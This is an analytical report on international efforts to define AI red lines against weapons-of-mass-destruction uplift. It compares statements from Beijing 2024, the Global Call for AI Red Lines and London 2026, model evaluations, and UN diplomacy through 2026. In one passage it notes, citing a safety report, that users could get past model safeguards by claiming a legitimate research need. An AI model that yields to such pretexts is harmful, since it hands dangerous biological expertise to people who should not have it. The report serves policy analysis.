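In September 2025 the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it. They urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, and to have them operational with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

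The organisers give examples of possible red lines. Their weapons example is a ban on deploying any system that would "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction" or breach the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. It clearly descends from the Beijing clause, but three words differ:

- "Facilitate" replaces "substantially increase", which lowers the bar a long way. Even a search engine arguably facilitates weapons development.
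- "Development" replaces "design", which settles the main ambiguity of the Beijing clause in favour of the broad reading.
- The prohibition is on "deployment", so a company could not breach it with a model it keeps to itself.

A critic of Anthropic and OpenAI would find this wording easier to use than the original. But the organisers do not endorse any specific red line, and they leave the definitions to future talks between scientists and diplomats.

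The organisers cite the 2025 designations when explaining why governments should act by 2026. They write that leading companies' own assessments place their newest models on a "medium" (Anthropic) to "high" (OpenAI) risk spectrum. This is imprecise, because Anthropic's thresholds have no "medium" level and OpenAI's "High" is a level of capability, not of risk, that the company applied as a precaution. The organisers use the designations only as evidence that the danger is getting close and that governments should hurry. They don't suggest that the companies had broken a limit.

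Elsewhere the organisers write that companies have started to implement red lines through their safety policies, and cite OpenAI's promise to halt development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. This example puts the red line at Critical rather than High, which helps OpenAI in biology, where it has never rated a model Critical. But in September 2026 OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and still released it. That hardly fits the organisers' definition of a red line, a ban on something "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances".

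The signatories include Hinton and the four IDAIS founders, but also OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. Zhipu, whose head had signed in Beijing, joined as an organisation under its newer name, Z.ai. Pachocki and Clinton are unlikely to have signed a text they read as a verdict on their employers.

### How the International AI Safety Report describes the designations

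Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose January 2025 edition found that AI was lowering some barriers to weapons development. Its first update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), came out in October, two months after GPT-5. The update said that AI systems "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons", but called the evidence limited and contested. It said that advice from AI could help experts as well as novices, and that users could get around many safeguards, for instance by claiming to need the information for legitimate research. It also said that developers had taken "a precautionary approach" despite incomplete evidence about real-world risks.

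"Could soon" implies "not yet", or at least "not demonstrably". The phrase is cautious, given that Anthropic and OpenAI had already released models in 2025 that they couldn't rule out as capable of helping someone make biological weapons.

The full *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) followed in February. Much as the companies had, it says that developers released the 2025 models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. That wording favours the companies' view that the designations were precautions, not findings. The report does not assess whether "could not rule out" meets the burden of proof that Bengio and the other Beijing signatories had placed on developers. But a survey of the evidence by many experts is not the place for that judgement, and Bengio, who chaired the report, may not share every emphasis.

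The 2026 edition is more useful in explaining why company thresholds are poor substitutes for a common line. Developers define their risk tiers differently, test at different intervals, and leave different safety margins between a test result and the threshold it is meant to warn of. Some commit to deleting a model's weights in the worst case, others only to pausing development. The same model could therefore exceed one company's limit but not another's.

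### London, April 2026

IDAIS held its fifth meeting at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. An announcement from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), contains the full declaration in English and in an official Chinese translation. According to the university, all four founders of IDAIS signed it.

The declaration does not mention the Beijing statement or use the words "red line". The signatories refer to their earlier work only generally, writing that they had "warned of exactly this dynamic", in which AI capabilities outpace the world's ability to prepare.

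The signatories are most urgent about cyberattacks, which they call an imminent threat, and they see the same pattern unfolding in biology "on a slower timeline". Still, several of their claims about biology concern existing systems. They write that frontier systems now do better than experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and solving laboratory problems, after doing much worse two years earlier. They cite controlled studies as evidence of "substantial virology uplift in protocol generation over Internet access alone". They add that, as of mid-2025, the systems could also assist non-experts in "some steps of laboratory work". In the Chinese version, this claim is slightly stronger, with the systems having already helped non-specialists complete such steps.

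The signatories expect that AI may "in the near future" make "high-consequence biological capabilities" available to people who lack them today, potentially including the ability to design pathogens more dangerous than anything in nature.

| | Beijing, March 2024 | London, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose abilities | "Actors", without limit | Mainly non-state actors, from terrorist groups to lone individuals |
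| Abilities to do what | Design weapons of mass destruction | Write virology protocols, do laboratory work, design pathogens |
| How much help | "Substantially increase" | "Substantial" for protocols, "some steps" in the laboratory |
| Compared with what | Not stated | For protocols, internet access alone |
| When | It must never happen | Lower-level capabilities now, high-consequence ones "in the near future" |
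| What should follow | Governance that prevents any breach | Stronger safeguards, government testing, restricted access |

### Did the scientists move the line?

The London text seems to describe a breach of the 2024 red line, at least on a broad reading of "design", which the organisers' own paraphrase of the Beijing clause supports. The scientists forbade a substantial increase in ability in 2024, and in 2026 they reported a substantial uplift, with a stated baseline. They also called the safeguards in use "far from adequate", which weakens the defence that a released product is safe even if the bare model isn't. But the signatories didn't call this a breach. They introduced a new and apparently higher bar, "high-consequence" capabilities, which they described as still in the future.

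The scientists never defined the new threshold. The declaration ends by referring to "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", which the official Chinese translation gives as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

The proposed remedies changed as well. The Beijing clause forbids any AI system from giving this kind of help to anyone. In London the signatories proposed restricting high-consequence capabilities to "validated users, such as researchers at vetted institutions", until society has better defences. Models could then still increase a vetted researcher's abilities, which the Beijing clause rules out. For open-weight models, the signatories recommended removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, but conceded that this alone is not a lasting solution. They asked developers to delay releasing models with dangerous cyber capabilities, but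 did not ask the same for models with dangerous biological ones. Manheim's joke about the reservoir managers who keep moving the sign seems to apply to these proposals, which read like advice for living with the capability.

The other possibility is that nobody has reached the line yet, and the wording gives this reading some support. "Substantial" describes the help that models give with writing virology protocols, which are not weapons of mass destruction. The signatories think AI is putting "lower-level biological capabilities" within reach of non-experts, but say only that it "may soon" give far more people the ability to cause mass casualties. That ability is roughly what makes a biological weapon a weapon of mass destruction, so "high-consequence" may be a new term for the old threshold. Their main example of a future capability, designing pathogens worse than any in nature, is also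 what the Beijing clause forbids on the strict reading.

The signatories' statement that advanced AI systems "can modify and design increasingly sophisticated pathogens", in the present tense, fits this second interpretation badly. They probably had specialised biological models in mind, since they go on to mention genome language models that have generated new viable organisms. Anyone trying to show that an AI system has crossed the line on the strict reading would do better to start with those models than with Opus 4 or GPT-5, but would still have to show that they substantially increase people's ability to design *weapons*.

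The declaration names no model, and by April 2026 "frontier AI systems" included several stronger than those of 2025. But the finding on protocols probably applies to the earlier models too, because the UK AI Security Institute had published the same kind of result in December 2025. If so, the signatories considered the help that models of that generation gave novices with written protocols "substantial".

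On balance the second interpretation fits the text better, but it doesn't explain the silence about the red line. If the scientists believed that the line was intact and that AI might soon cross it, they had an excellent reason to mention it. The declaration doesn't indicate why they didn't. They may have decided that red lines achieve little without enforcement, wanted a text that governments hostile to global rules could accept, or failed to agree on whether the line still held.

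The signatories criticised the way such decisions are made. In 2025, the developers' own executives had made them. The signatories asked leading AI countries to test frontier systems for "meaningful uplift" to both experts and non-experts, and proposed graded oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Authorities would get early access to potentially dangerous systems "so consequential judgements are not left to developers alone".

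### Attempts to make the line measurable

The Beijing signatories had wanted researchers to make the red lines testable before any model came close to crossing them. The most direct attempt was a risk management framework published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai, and Concordia AI, whose head signed the Shanghai statement.

It has two lines. A red line marks an intolerable outcome, and a yellow line marks a concrete threat scenario that could lead to one, as an early warning. The lines divide models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can release a green model with routine monitoring. They must give a yellow model stronger protections and control its deployment. For a red model, they must suspend development or deployment until they have reduced the risk enough. This red line is less strict than the Beijing one because developers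 can resume afterwards.

To place a model, evaluators consider who might misuse it, what that person or group would be trying to do, and which of the model's abilities would help. For biology, the possible attackers range from novices with equipment at home to organisations with hundreds of researchers. They might copy a known agent, make one more harmful or develop a new one. The framework divides an attack into six stages: choosing an idea, designing the weapon, acquiring materials, building the weapon, releasing it and amplifying its effects. This description of "assistance" is much more usable than the Beijing clause, and the word "design" doesn't have to cover everything.

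The laboratory then tested 18 models and reported the results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. None crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out that most of them were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. Anthropic and OpenAI reached nearly the same verdict about their own models that summer, and they responded roughly as the framework prescribes, with stronger protections and a controlled release. The framework therefore supports treating the 2025 designations as early warnings.

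The laboratory did not test Opus 4, ChatGPT agent or GPT-5, so its results can't settle the matter. It stopped adding models on 10 July, before OpenAI had released ChatGPT agent or GPT-5. It did test Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released without ASL-3 protections. Sonnet 4 found 44.6% of the errors planted in laboratory protocols, OpenAI's small o4-mini model found 45.1%, and human experts found 38.4%. On a multiple-choice test of troubleshooting, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.9% and the experts scored 79%.

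The finding that no model crossed a red line is also weaker than it sounds, because the laboratory relied on automated question sets, which it describes as proxies for trials with people. It wrote that any further claims about biology and chemistry would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. In its chapter on cyberattacks, it conceded that current benchmarks aren't comprehensive or realistic enough to evaluate the red line properly, and that experts would have to make the final judgement. On one test of hazardous biology, every model beat the human baseline of 60.5%, including a small Alibaba model from an older generation that scored 73.5%. If beating the experts on that test meant a model was dangerous, almost any chatbot would be dangerous. The laboratory has defined a red line more clearly than IDAIS did, but it still has no test that could show a model has crossed it.

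Others have tried to define the line through discussion. The Future Society held the Athens Roundtable in London on 4 December 2025, with the OECD and UNESCO as partners and, according to its *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026), 140 participants. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* held a workshop at the roundtable, and they say CBRN uplift was one of six areas of risk that came up independently at every workshop they held.

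That agreement covers which subjects need a red line, which is much easier to agree on than where to draw it. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) states that its proposed lines "do not represent full consensus among participants", only ideas that gathered notable support. Almost everyone can agree that AI shouldn't help people make weapons of mass destruction, but that leaves open how much help is too much, for whom and compared with what.

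The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, began a list of possible misuses of AI in a March 2026 report. The campaign's organisers hope that such lists can lead to red lines. The biological weapons treaty has no comparable organisation to draw up such a list.

### The end-of-2026 deadline

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not agreed on the red lines that the Global Call demanded. The organisers' own plan was more modest. They hoped that states would endorse some initial lines at the AI summit in India in February, that a UN dialogue in Geneva would set out clear and verifiable ones in July, and that by December either the General Assembly or a group of willing states would invite or launch negotiations on a treaty. Even if all this had happened, governments would have ended the year at the start of negotiations,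 far from an operational agreement with enforcement.

The organisers held a workshop during the Indian summit, but their list of the campaign's achievements includes no endorsement by states. *From AI to 'killer robots'* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appealed in Geneva for far-reaching worldwide controls on AI. Two months later, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for agreed international red lines, according to *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026).

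Governments were paying attention to AI. At the General Assembly in September, 128 of 194 speakers brought it up, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued there that AI was making dangerous biological and chemical expertise more accessible, which would make it a matter for the Council.

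The main obstacle was the United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. President Trump told the Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The United States reached a deal with China, but the Center on International Cooperation describes it as a narrow one about AI incidents.

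On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) lists what he said countries needed, including independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Independent evaluation would meet a demand the IDAIS signatories made in Venice and again in London. But his list did not include red lines, and his timetable runs almost eleven months past the campaign's deadline.
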